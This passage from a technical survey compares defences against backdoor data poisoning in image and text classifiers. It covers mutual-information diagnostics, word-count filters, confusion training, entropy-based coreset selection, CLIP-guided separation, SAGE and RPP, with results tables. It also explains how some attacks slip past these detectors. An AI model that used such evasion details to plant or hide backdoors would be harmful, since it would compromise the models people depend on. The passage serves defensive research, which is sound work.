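| CIFAR-10, 10% | BadNets | 0.390 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| | WaNet | 0.326 | 0.473 | 0.400 |
| | Blend | 0.392 | 0.496 | 0.444 |
| | Adap-Blend | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| | LC (25% of class 0) | 0.593 | 0.463 | 0.528 |
| | FTrojan | 0.416 | 0.683 | 0.550 |
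| CIFAR-10, 1% | LC (10% of class 0) | 0.418 | 0.512 | 0.465 |
| | BadNets | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.480 |
| | WaNet | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| | Blend | 0.711 | 0.370 | 0.540 |
| SVHN, 10% | LC (25% of class 0) | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| | BadNets | 0.595 | 0.469 | 0.532 |
| | WaNet | 0.488 | 0.677 | 0.583 |
| | Blend | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.615 |

BadNets has the lowest score in the first setting and the second lowest in the other two, although a person can easily see its patch. FTrojan's changes are practically invisible, but it has the highest score in the first setting. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack that is hard for people to see isn't necessarily hard to detect inside the network.

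BadNets does well overall mostly because of the I(T;Y_pred) half of the score, whose interpretation as confidence is doubtful. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, its I(X;T) half is almost the same as Blend's, because the absolute value treats being too high and being too low alike. On SVHN, its I(X;T) half is the largest of the four. The table gives no error bars and no score for a network trained on clean data. Since class 0 is the target in every attack, a natural difference between class 0 and the other classes would also raise the score.

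The score doesn't measure how hard an attack is to detect. BadNets, Blend and WaNet all score higher at 1% than at 10%, although class 0 as a whole looks more normal at 1%. One reason is that the triggered group counts for a third of the score however few images it contains, and a defender can't measure that group without first finding it.

### What a defender could compute

As in their tests of the estimator, Liu and colleagues knew which images carried the trigger, so the method can be used to diagnose a known attack but not yet to detect an unknown one. They suggest monitoring mutual information during training and responding by stopping early or removing neurons, but they don't test this.

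Without that knowledge, a defender could still train a noisy network and estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred) for each labelled class. Estimating both quantities once in each of the four phases would require training 80 critics for ten classes. The defender would then look for a class whose curves differ from the rest, but clean classes can also differ, for example if one contains more varied pictures. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest this comparison might reveal BadNets at 10%, but probably not Blend at 10% or any of the tested attacks at the lower rates.

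For BadNets at 10%, counting labels would be much easier, since class 0 is about twice as large as any other class. LC doesn't change the label counts, so a defender might learn something new from the early rise in class 0's I(X;T). But that rise was measured in an attack that poisoned a quarter of the class, and there is no test of how often clean classes show a similar rise.

A defender could also look at the individual terms that InfoNCE averages. For an image in a clear cluster, the ideal term is log(1/p), where p is the fraction of the class's images in that cluster. In the 1% attack, if all 500 triggered images form one cluster, each has a term of log(5,450/500) = 2.39. If the 4,950 clean images also form one cluster, each has a term of only 0.10, so the triggered images stand out. But if the clean images form 20 equal clusters, each has a term of 3.09, and the triggered images score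 lower. Without knowing how the clean images cluster, the defender wouldn't know whether to inspect the images with the highest or lowest terms.

One could also split each class into clusters and then estimate I(X;T) within each one. A large cluster with a value near zero might contain images with a Blend or WaNet backdoor, or just near-identical photographs. Detection would depend mostly on the clustering, which would probably fail for LC because its triggered images merge with the clean ones.

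### Repairing the network

Mutual information can also help repair a network without identifying any poisoned data. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method for repairing encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for classifiers to use. A backdoored encoder can pass its backdoor to every classifier built on it.

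MIMIC trains a new encoder, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher. The student starts with random weights, and the defender needs a small set of clean images, 4% of the original training data in the main tests. The method has three steps:

1. Use MINE to estimate the mutual information between each of the teacher's layers and its final features on the clean images.
2. Give layers with higher estimates more weight.
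3. Train the student to match the teacher's final features and, according to these weights, the image regions to which each layer responds most strongly. A further term trains the student to give similar features to altered versions of the same image.

The aim is to copy the teacher's normal behaviour while its backdoor is inactive. Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on BadEncoder, an attack that tampers with the encoder's training, and on BASSL, the data-poisoning attack from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. The table gives averages over six dataset combinations and includes MEDIC, the existing defence with the lowest attack success rate on both attacks.

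| Attack | Measure | No defence | MEDIC | MIMIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | Attack success rate | 97.7% | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| BadEncoder | Clean accuracy | 76.3% | 65.8% | 76.8% |
| BASSL | Attack success rate | 50.7% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| BASSL | Clean accuracy | 72.9% | 66.3% | 74.5% |

For BadEncoder, MIMIC lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in four of the six combinations, but gains on SVHN offset these losses in the average. On ordinary classifiers with BadNets backdoors, MIMIC reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 6%, but accuracy fell by about 6 points. Han and colleagues also report three accuracy values for clean encoders after applying MIMIC. These match the values for the encoders repaired after BadEncoder to two decimal places, so they may not be separate measurements.

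The theory behind the layer weights is weak. Han and colleagues use the data processing inequality to prove that mutual information with the final features can't decrease from one layer to the next, and conclude that most of the useful features are in the last layer. But in an encoder without noise, every layer determines the final features, Z, so the true mutual information is the same for every layer and equals the entropy H(Z). The differences in MINE's estimates probably reflect how easily its critic can predict the final features from each layer, which could still be a useful guide. In their ablation test, removing the weights increased the attack success rate.

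Han and colleagues also measured a poisoned encoder on triggered images and found negligible mutual information at every layer. This is expected if the backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same features, because H(Z) is then small, and it is similar to the near-zero I(X;T) for Blend. Like Liu and colleagues, they could make this measurement only because they already had the trigger.

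## Detectors that look for the link between trigger and label without a full estimate

Measuring how much information a network carries about a trigger requires images already identified as containing the trigger. A defender without such images can still clean a dataset, without fully estimating mutual information, by finding the examples whose label depends on something other than their ordinary content. Defenders have looked for these examples by counting words, training on deliberately wrong labels, tracking which examples a network learns first, and comparing the data with an outside reference. Each method detects only part of the dependence between input and label, and that part largely determines which attacks it misses.

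### Counting words

In text, the trigger is often a word or a phrase, so a defender can test each word in the vocabulary as a possible trigger and estimate its link to the label by counting, as in the email example. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive. The attacker's trigger word appears in 100 reviews, all labelled positive, so its PMI with the positive label is log(1/0.5) = 0.69. The ordinary word "delightful" also appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive, so its PMI is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

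PMI ignores how often a word occurs. A misspelling that appears once, in a positive review, has the same PMI as the trigger. The z-score corrects for this by dividing the excess of positive labels by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p(y|w) − p(y)) / √(p(y)(1 − p(y))/n)

Here n is the number of reviews that contain the word w, and p(y|w) is the share of those reviews labeled y. For the trigger, z = 0.5/0.05 = 10, and for "delightful", z = 0.4/0.05 = 8. The table also gives the mutual information between the label and W, which records whether a review contains the word. The counts are invented.

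| Word | Reviews containing it | Positive | PMI | z | I(W;Y), nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 100 | 100 | 0.69 | 10.0 | 0.0070 |
| "Delightful" | 100 | 90 | 0.59 | 8.0 | 0.0037 |
| "Good" | 1,000 | 700 | 0.34 | 12.6 | 0.0091 |
| A misspelling | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

The z-score and mutual information are closely related. Multiplying I(W;Y) by twice the number of reviews gives a standard statistic for testing independence, which is roughly z² when the dependence is weak. Both rank "good" above the trigger because a moderate link in 1,000 reviews is stronger evidence of dependence than a perfect link in 100.

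This is why ordinary sentiment words become false alarms. A high z-score shows that a word and a label are not independent, and in film reviews "delightful" and "good" do depend on the label, so a threshold that only rules out chance will flag them all. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With balanced labels, a word in n reviews can't have a z-score above √n, so the trigger can't exceed 10, while an ordinary word that is 90% positive passes 10 once it appears in 157 reviews. Requiring both a high PMI and a high z-score would single out the trigger in this table, but the attacker could put the trigger in a few negative reviews to make it look much like "delightful".

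If we split a text into content S and trigger B, word counts measure I(B;Y) and ignore S. I(B;Y) is usefully above zero for both clean-label and dirty-label backdoors, but it is also above zero for words that legitimately predict the label, such as "delightful". These words differ from triggers in I(B;Y|S), at least for a dirty-label attack. If we cover up "delightful", the rest of the review usually still reads as positive, whereas a review with the trigger may read as negative throughout despite its positive label.

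He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned word counts into a filter. It needs only the labelled texts, with no model and no clean reference:

1. Compute the z-score of every word with the label.
2. Shortlist the words whose z-scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the average z-score.
3. Remove every training example that contains a shortlisted word and has the label linked to it.

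A second version counts, instead of words, paths through each sentence's parse tree to catch triggers that are unusual grammatical structures. A combined version runs the parse-tree filter and then the word filter.

He et al. tested the filters on film reviews, tweets, news articles and question–answer pairs, with 20% of each training set poisoned. When the triggers were rare strings such as "cf", the word filter caught every poisoned example and flagged at most 3.6% of the clean ones. It also caught every poisoned example when the attacker inserted the sentence "I watched this movie" into film reviews, but it flagged 24.6% of the clean reviews, probably because words such as "this" and "movie" are common in clean reviews and the filter removes every review that combines them with the target label. On the other datasets, where the inserted sentence was "no cross, no crown", it flagged at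 most 5.5% of the clean examples.

The filter worked less well against a grammatical trigger, which an attacker plants by paraphrasing sentences to fit a fixed template. On the news articles, the combined filter removed about 93% of these poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the remaining ones, about 2% of the filtered data, were enough to teach the model the backdoor. The filter also failed completely against the rare strings when its features were pairs of adjacent words, probably because the attacker inserted the strings at random positions, so the same pair rarely occurred twice.

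The cut-off of 18 standard deviations suits heavy poisoning. A sentence inserted into 20% of 67,349 balanced reviews can reach a z-score of about 116. The trigger in our example, with a z-score of 10, would fall well short of the cut-off, because the z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 even if no word were linked to the label, and sentiment words make it larger. He and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates with the grammar trigger. At a rate of 1% on film reviews, the word filter caught 83% of the poisoned examples and flagged 19% of the clean ones.

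He and colleagues describe their method as a search for spurious correlations, features that predict the label in a dataset but aren't part of the real task. They adopt a principle from earlier work that a legitimate simple feature should occur equally often with every label. By that standard, "delightful" is spurious too. We make the connection with mutual information ourselves, but it follows directly from the counts.

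An attacker can use the same statistic. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) presents a clean-label attack that works ordinary words into texts with the target label, choosing words whose z-scores can be made highest. The planted words should therefore rank high on a defender's list, but they will appear alongside genuine sentiment words and look normal to a reader. The paper also proposes a defence that deletes suspicious words and keeps the rest of the text, so a false alarm does less harm.

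### Destroying the link between content and label

Images have no fixed vocabulary, so a defender can't list every possible trigger. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called *confusion training*, which does not require such a list. It prevents a network from using an image's content to predict the label, then checks which examples the network can still classify. The defender needs the suspect dataset and a small set of clean images, 2,000 by default for CIFAR-10.

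1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor along with the ordinary task.
2. Continue training with two batches at a time. One contains suspect examples with their given labels. The other contains clean images with random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
3. Give the loss on the clean batch λ − 1 times the weight of the loss on the suspect batch.
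4. Flag every suspect example whose given label the network still predicts.

The clean images don't need labels, because the network from the first step is accurate enough to show which labels would be wrong. Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure for several rounds. After each round they drop the examples with the highest loss, which concentrates the poison in what remains. They also use clustering to guess the target class, and flag examples only in that class.

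We can calculate what an ideal network would do in the ten-class example if the clean images have the same mix of classes as the suspect ones. With λ = 20, for example, an untriggered picture of a horse comes with the label "horse" with a weight of 1 and with the nine wrong labels with a total weight of 19. The network gives "horse" a probability of 5% and each wrong label 10.6%, so it no longer predicts "horse". A triggered horse with the label 0 never occurs in the clean batches, so nothing contradicts its label, and the network still predicts 0. The weight has to be large because, with ten classes and λ below 10, "horse" would remain the most likely label for the untriggered picture.

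The method thus removes most of I(S;Y) and leaves I(B;Y|S), the information that the trigger adds to the content. It can find clean-label backdoors even though their I(B;Y|S) is zero in the poisoned dataset, where the content already fixes the label. After the random labels weaken the link between content and label, a triggered dog is still always labeled "dog", while an untriggered dog is labeled "dog" only 5% of the time, so the trigger now adds information. This account is an interpretation, since Qi and colleagues write about "decoupling" the benign correlations and don't frame the method as a measurement of information.

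Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, Qi and colleagues' detector caught at least 94% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. It caught 100% of the poisoned images in the two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, it caught more than 99% of the poisoned images in three attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that a network has more difficulty memorising individual clean images when the dataset is larger, which would explain the lower rate of false alarms.

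The FPR depends on how well the clean images represent the rest. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, it ranged from 2% to 21% across the attacks and was 12.5% with no attack. The method was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those two architectures being harder to train.

An attacker can also make the trigger's effect depend on the content. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each image to the next class up, so that a triggered 3 becomes a 4. At a poisoning rate of 1% spread evenly across ten classes, the triggered images have the same label frequencies as the others, so I(B;Y) is zero. A defender who counted how often each feature occurs with each label would miss the trigger. But I(B;Y|S) is h(0.01) = 0.056 nats, all of the trigger's entropy. An ideal network would keep this link during confusion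 training, but a real one must recognise the 3 to predict 4, and the random labels interfere with that recognition. Confusion training still found 87% of the poisoned images in this attack, with an FPR of 2.2%. When the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no new pattern, it found 84%.

Confusion training was much less effective against some newer clean-label backdoors. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it on three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects which images of the target class to poison because some contribute more to its success. After filtering, the attack success rates were still 57%, 76% and 81%, compared with 90% to 94% without a defence. On Narcissus, another clean-label attack, confusion training reduced the rate from 91% to 10%. The method can therefore work against some clean-label attacks, and it isn't clear which property of Wicked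 Oddities makes it fail.

### Low uncertainty during training

A defender with no clean images can instead measure how certain a network is about each example during training. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) does this to select a coreset, a smaller subset on which a model trains almost as well as on the full dataset. Coreset methods commonly keep the examples the network is uncertain about, because it can still learn the most from them. Triggered images are usually easy to learn, so the network becomes certain about them early and the selection tends to leave them out. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also relies on triggered images being easy to learn when it treats the examples with the lowest loss as suspect.

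The uncertainty about an image x in epoch t is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities:

H_t(x) = −Σ_c p_t(c|x) log p_t(c|x)

For each epoch, the method rescales these values so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An image's cumulative entropy is the average of its rescaled values over all epochs so far.

Averaging over epochs helps because the network's certainty in a single epoch is unreliable. In a made-up example, a triggered image has rescaled entropies of 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10 over five epochs, and a clean image has 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. In the last epoch the network is more certain about the clean image, so a defender who used only that epoch would keep the triggered image and drop the clean one. The averages are 0.06 for the triggered image and 0.37 for the clean one, which correctly ranks the triggered image as more suspicious.

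Zhao and Wressnegger saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 with a Blend attack at a 5% poisoning rate. When they kept 40% of the images using the entropy from a single epoch, the subset often contained many poisoned images, and the problem grew worse late in training as the difference in certainty shrank. Using cumulative entropy instead brought the share of poisoned images close to zero.

They found that cumulative entropy alone was not enough against more complex attacks, so the full method adds further steps:

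1. Train on all the data for a few warm-up epochs, and use the average entropy of the correctly classified examples as a threshold to set the size of the coreset.
2. In each later epoch, train on the full dataset once, and then pick out the examples with above-average entropy.
3. Train on those uncertain examples with softened labels, which still favour the given label but spread some probability over the others. This makes the network less certain about them and widens the gap between them and the triggered images.
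4. Update the cumulative entropy of every example.
5. At the end, train a new model from scratch on the examples with the highest values.

Zhao and Wressnegger report that this stopped all the backdoors they tested, with accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data. But the method doesn't try to keep every clean example, so its false positives don't mean the same thing as a filter's. If a subset contains 40% of a dataset and none of its 5% of poisoned images, the method has dropped 58% of the clean images. Most of these are probably typical, easy images that a model can do without. The list of dropped images would give little help to a defender who wanted to know which images to inspect or whom to blame.

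The score doesn't isolate either term of the split exactly. In the ideal ten-class example, content and trigger together determine every label, so a network that had learned everything would be certain about all the images. Certainty differs between images only because a network can use the trigger before it can use the content. In the terms introduced earlier, the method responds to usable information, where the family of models contains only briefly trained networks. Zhao and Wressnegger use Shannon entropy only to measure a network's uncertainty, so the connection to usable information is an interpretation.

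Since the entropy is computed only from the network's predictions, the given label affects it only through training. If a fifth of the labels are random flips, an ideal network has the same entropy for an image of a 7 labelled 7 as for an identical image labelled 3. The method is therefore unlikely to find ordinary label flipping. It would also miss a backdoor that the network learned no faster than the real task.

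### A pretrained model as the reference

A clean reference model can check the given label directly, but training one requires clean data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on the defender's dataset.

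The method computes two losses for every example. The first is −log p(y|x) under CLIP, where y is the given label. If CLIP assigns a picture of a horse a probability of 0.001 for "aeroplane" and 0.9 for "horse", the losses for those labels are 6.91 and 0.11. This loss is the clean-reference PMI with its sign reversed, apart from a term that depends only on the label. A high loss means that the content doesn't explain the label. For a dirty-label backdoor, the loss therefore responds to what the trigger adds in I(B;Y|S), but it responds equally to random label flips and honest mistakes.

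CLIP, like any clean reference, does not help detect a clean-label backdoor. The second loss therefore comes from a network trained on the suspect data for five epochs. A low value of this loss is suspicious, as is low cumulative entropy. A poisoned example can be abnormal because its label fits its content too poorly or because the network learns it too easily, and the two scores cover both cases.

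Xu and colleagues convert both losses to percentile ranks between 0 and 1. An example counts as triggered if its CLIP rank is above 1 − σ₂ or its rank in the suspect network is below σ₂, and as clean if it is far enough from both extremes. The remaining examples form a mixed group. This rule always marks a fixed minimum share of the data as triggered. With σ₂ = 5%, between 5% and 10% of the examples would count as triggered even without an attack, so a defender can't use the split to determine whether the dataset contains poison.

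The next stage repairs the backdoored network. It trains the network further on the clean group, reverses its training on the triggered group, and makes its predictions on the triggered group more like CLIP's. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%, this lowered the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, with none above 0.7%. One of these attacks was FLIP, a label-only backdoor in which no training image contains the trigger. The images therefore contain nothing unusual, but the wrong labels still have a high loss under CLIP.

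These results are for the repaired network and don't show how accurately the two scores separated the examples. Xu and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 0.7% using a CLIP model with only 7.5% accuracy. Such an inaccurate model is little help in identifying wrong labels, so the low attack success rate in that test probably came in large part from the second score and the repair. They describe the approach as an "entropy perspective", but their score is the surprise of a single label, and they don't relate it to mutual information.

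The method is likely to work less well on classes that CLIP can't recognise by name, such as faults in an unfamiliar machine. Every label would then have a high loss, so the ranking would depend more on CLIP's poor recognition of the classes than on the attacker's changes.

### Verified examples of poison

The references so far describe only clean data, but *SAGE* also uses examples that someone has confirmed to be poisoned. In the default setting for CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified images from the suspect dataset: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and then only compares images.

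For a suspect image x, the score is a weighted average over the verified images j:

score(x) = Σ_j e^(τ·sim(x,j)) g_j / Σ_j e^(τ·sim(x,j))

g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity of the features, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Because there are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones, SAGE removes an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. If it is equally similar to all the clean images, and equally similar to both poisoned ones, the required gap is log(10)/τ. The paper gives two values of τ for what appear to be the same default settings, 13.0 and 3.5, which imply gaps of 0.18 and 0.65. The second would be very demanding, since cosine similarity can't exceed 1.

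Han and colleagues tested SAGE mainly on triggerless attacks, in which correctly labelled but slightly altered images make the trained model misclassify one particular test image. In each of nine settings with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images (0.6% to 1.0%), and the attack success rate afterwards was at most 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but removing them still reduced the attack success rate from 30% to 10%.

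It was less effective against clean-label backdoors. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus but remained between 27% and 46% for the three versions of Wicked Oddities. All three of these rates were still lower than after confusion training.

SAGE estimates the probability that an image is poisoned given its features. It doesn't use the class label, and it measures neither term of the split. In information-theoretic terms, the relevant dependence is between the input and whether it is poisoned, rather than between the input and its label. This is why SAGE can work on clean-label attacks, where the label fits the content and the dependence between them looks normal. Han and colleagues describe the method only in terms of similarity. Its weak point is the assumption that the remaining poisoned images resemble the verified ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker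 could make the poisoned images more varied, but they haven't tested this.

### What a clean reference costs

A defender who uses reference data must trust that data instead of the dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take their own photographs or use a trustworthy source. Han and colleagues list earlier defences that assume the defender has 100 or 1,000 verified clean images, and one that assumes 20% of the training data (10,000 images for CIFAR-10).

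A sample taken from the suspect dataset still needs to be verified. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 images contains at least one poisoned image 63% of the time. Han and colleagues cite a finding that one poisoned image among 100 was enough to make a detector based on image frequencies perform worse than chance.

Confusion training can fail in this way when too many of the supposedly clean images carry the trigger. Suppose 1% of the suspect data carries it, and λ is again 20. If two of the 2,000 supposedly clean images also carry it, an ideal network gives the target label a probability of 34% for a triggered image, still far more than any other label. If 20 of them carry it, as we would expect in a random sample from the suspect data, the probability drops to 5%, the same as for the true label of an ordinary image. The random labels have then destroyed both the trigger's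 link to the label and the content's, so the method can no longer distinguish the two links.

Human inspection is also unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels. This is a particular problem for SAGE, which needs two confirmed poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a defender would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two if they missed none, and about 1,400 if they missed 86%. The set of 22 images is therefore small mainly because it excludes the images someone had to inspect to find the poisoned ones. An organisation that has investigated an attack may already have such examples.

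The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. If the clean set contains no lorries, a clean picture of a lorry has no close match there, and its similarity to the poisoned images counts for more.

Using a public model such as CLIP avoids the inspection, but nobody has checked all of its 400 million training pairs. Xu and colleagues report that their method still removed the backdoor when CLIP itself had one. That is plausible when the two triggers differ, since CLIP's backdoor stays inactive on images without its trigger. The case would be harder if an attacker had planted the same trigger and target label in both models, because CLIP's output would then agree with the wrong label.

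## How detectors are tested and what the tests found

To test a detector, researchers poison a dataset themselves, so that they know which examples it should flag. The standard experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a dataset, an attack and a poisoning rate, and check that a network trained on the poisoned data learns the backdoor.
2. Give the detector the data without the answers, plus any clean images it needs, and let it score every example.
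3. Set the threshold without using the answers.
4. Compare the flags with the answers and report the TPR and FPR.
5. Remove the flagged examples and train a new network on the rest.
6. Report the new network's accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate.

A researcher who set the threshold after seeing which examples were poisoned would get better results than a defender could. Even a fixed rule can depend on information a defender lacks. Spectral signatures, a detector that looks for outliers among a class's features, removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, and a defender has to guess that expected number. Some papers avoid the threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but a defender still has to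 choose a threshold.

The last two steps are necessary because the backdoor depends on how many poisoned examples remain, and the TPR measures only the share found. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, report a TPR of 90.06% for their detector on a BadNets attack that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which leaves 497 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, report a 100% attack success rate for BadNets on the same dataset with 150 poisoned images (0.3%). The remaining 497 images could therefore well be enough for a working backdoor, although the two papers may have used different triggers.

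### Precision at low poisoning rates

TPR and FPR also don't show how many of the flags are correct. That share is the precision, and it depends on the poisoning rate π:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose 500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 475 poisoned examples and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The table shows the same detector at other poisoning rates.

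| Poisoning rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Poisoned examples left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% | 250 |
| 1% | 475 | 2,475 | 16% | 25 |
| 0.1% | about 48 | about 2,498 | 2% | 2 or 3 |
| No attack | 0 | 2,500 | 0% | 0 |

Whether this matters depends on what the defender does next. Deleting all 2,950 examples flagged at the 1% poisoning rate also removes 5% of the clean data, which probably wouldn't hurt most models much if the false flags were spread evenly. A person who inspected the flagged examples instead would look at about six images for each poisoned one. The FPR would have to fall below 1% for half the flags to be correct at this poisoning rate.

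Many papers also report the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR and therefore depends on the poisoning rate too. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one detector that Zhang and colleagues tested had a TPR of 99.8%, an FPR of 1.5% and an F1 score of 87.6%. If the TPR and FPR stayed the same at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only a quarter of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

### A comparison of thirteen detectors

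Lin and colleagues compared their detector, RPP (randomized probability perturbation), with 12 others on ten backdoor attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a variant of ResNet-18. They don't state the poisoning rate for this comparison, only that every attack had a success rate above 90%. This excludes weak attacks, which are often harder to detect.

RPP relies on the stability of triggered images under noise. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, adds random Gaussian noise to each image three times, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change:

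score(x) = average over the noise of max_c |p(c|x) − p(c|x + noise)|

A strong trigger usually keeps the prediction at the target label despite the noise, so triggered images tend to have low scores. The defender scores 100 clean images and sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. RPP flags every suspect image that scores at or below the threshold.

The table gives TPR / FPR in percent for six of the detectors on two attacks. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, uses a faint trigger that the attacker optimises to look like the target class to a network. ASSET trains a network to lower its loss on a small clean set and raise it on the suspect data, so the two effects roughly cancel for clean examples and the poisoned ones stand out. TED tracks how an image's position among other images changes from layer to layer. In the columns marked 100:1, the largest class has 100 times as many images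 as each of the others.

| Detector | BadNets, balanced | Narcissus, balanced | BadNets, 100:1 | Narcissus, 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 9.3 / 26.7 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 / 3.9 | 1.8 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 1.6 |
| Confusion training | 93.9 / 8.7 | 22.1 / 17.5 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 9.3 |
| ASSET | 89.9 / 17.8 | 92.1 / 4.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.2 / 2.2 |
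| TED | 100.0 / 2.9 | 91.7 / 10.5 | 76.9 / 9.3 | 65.5 / 19.5 |
| RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 96.1 / 19.6 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 67.4 / 18.7 |

On balanced data, all six detectors find most of the BadNets images, but three of them miss most of the Narcissus images. Results on BadNets alone are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector handles clean-label attacks such as Narcissus. RPP has the highest TPR on Narcissus, but it also flags almost a fifth of the clean images. On BadNets it flags 5.9% of the clean images, which would still be a problem at a low poisoning rate. At 0.3%, the rate in several of the paper's other experiments, fewer than one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

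Confusion training found only 22% of the poisoned images in this test, but in the SAGE experiments it reduced the attack success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 10%. Finding so few poisoned images would not normally have such a large effect, so the two set-ups probably differed in some important way.

### What RPP certifies

Lin and colleagues describe RPP as a certified detector and give two guarantees, one of which limits the FPR. If a new clean image is statistically interchangeable with the 100 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions among theirs. The probability that it falls at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score is then 6/101, or 5.9%.

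In the balanced comparison, however, RPP's FPR ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% across the ten attacks. This may be because the network had trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images, so the two groups weren't interchangeable. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues took both the calibration and test images from a pool they had set aside, and the FPR stayed within the limit.

The other guarantee concerns the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Lin and colleagues claim that RPP is certain to detect a triggered image if this size is at least

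σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(u)]

Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The network gives the triggered image the target label with probability p, and ζ is an upper bound on that image's score. The term u is an upper bound on the probability that the network assigns the target label to the same image with noise but no trigger.

The printed proof seems to support only a weaker claim. It assumes a score of at most ζ and derives that the trigger must have at least this size. This would show that a large trigger is necessary for a low score, but not sufficient. A defender couldn't check the condition for a suspect image anyway, because it involves the unknown trigger.

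### Imbalanced classes

In the 100:1 version of CIFAR-10, class 0 keeps its 5,000 images and each of the other nine classes has 50, so class 0 makes up 92% of the data. The dirty-label attacker relabels images from the small classes as class 0. Targeting the largest class makes the attack easier because the network already tends to predict it. On a very imbalanced version of MNIST, 18 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 95%.

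Class imbalance also makes detection harder. Many detectors compare an example with statistics for its class, which are poor when the class has only 50 images. In a class of 5,000, a handful of triggered images may not form a visible cluster. According to Lin and colleagues, confusion training fails on imbalanced data because the network predicts the largest class for most clean images, so clean images in that class also have a low loss and look like triggered ones.

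Class imbalance can also cause false alarms. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and treats an unchanged predicted label as a sign of poisoning. On MNIST with a 100:1 imbalance, it found all the BadNets images but also flagged 84% of the clean ones, because a network biased towards one class keeps predicting that class even when the pixel values change.

RPP handles class imbalance better because it scores each image separately and its threshold adapts to the network. The threshold was about 0.5 on balanced data and 0.001 at 200:1. RPP's TPR still fell at 200:1, to 83% for BadNets and 57% for Narcissus. On ten classes of iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of plant and animal photographs, it found 75% to 87% of the poisoned images across six attacks, with FPRs of 11% to 24%.

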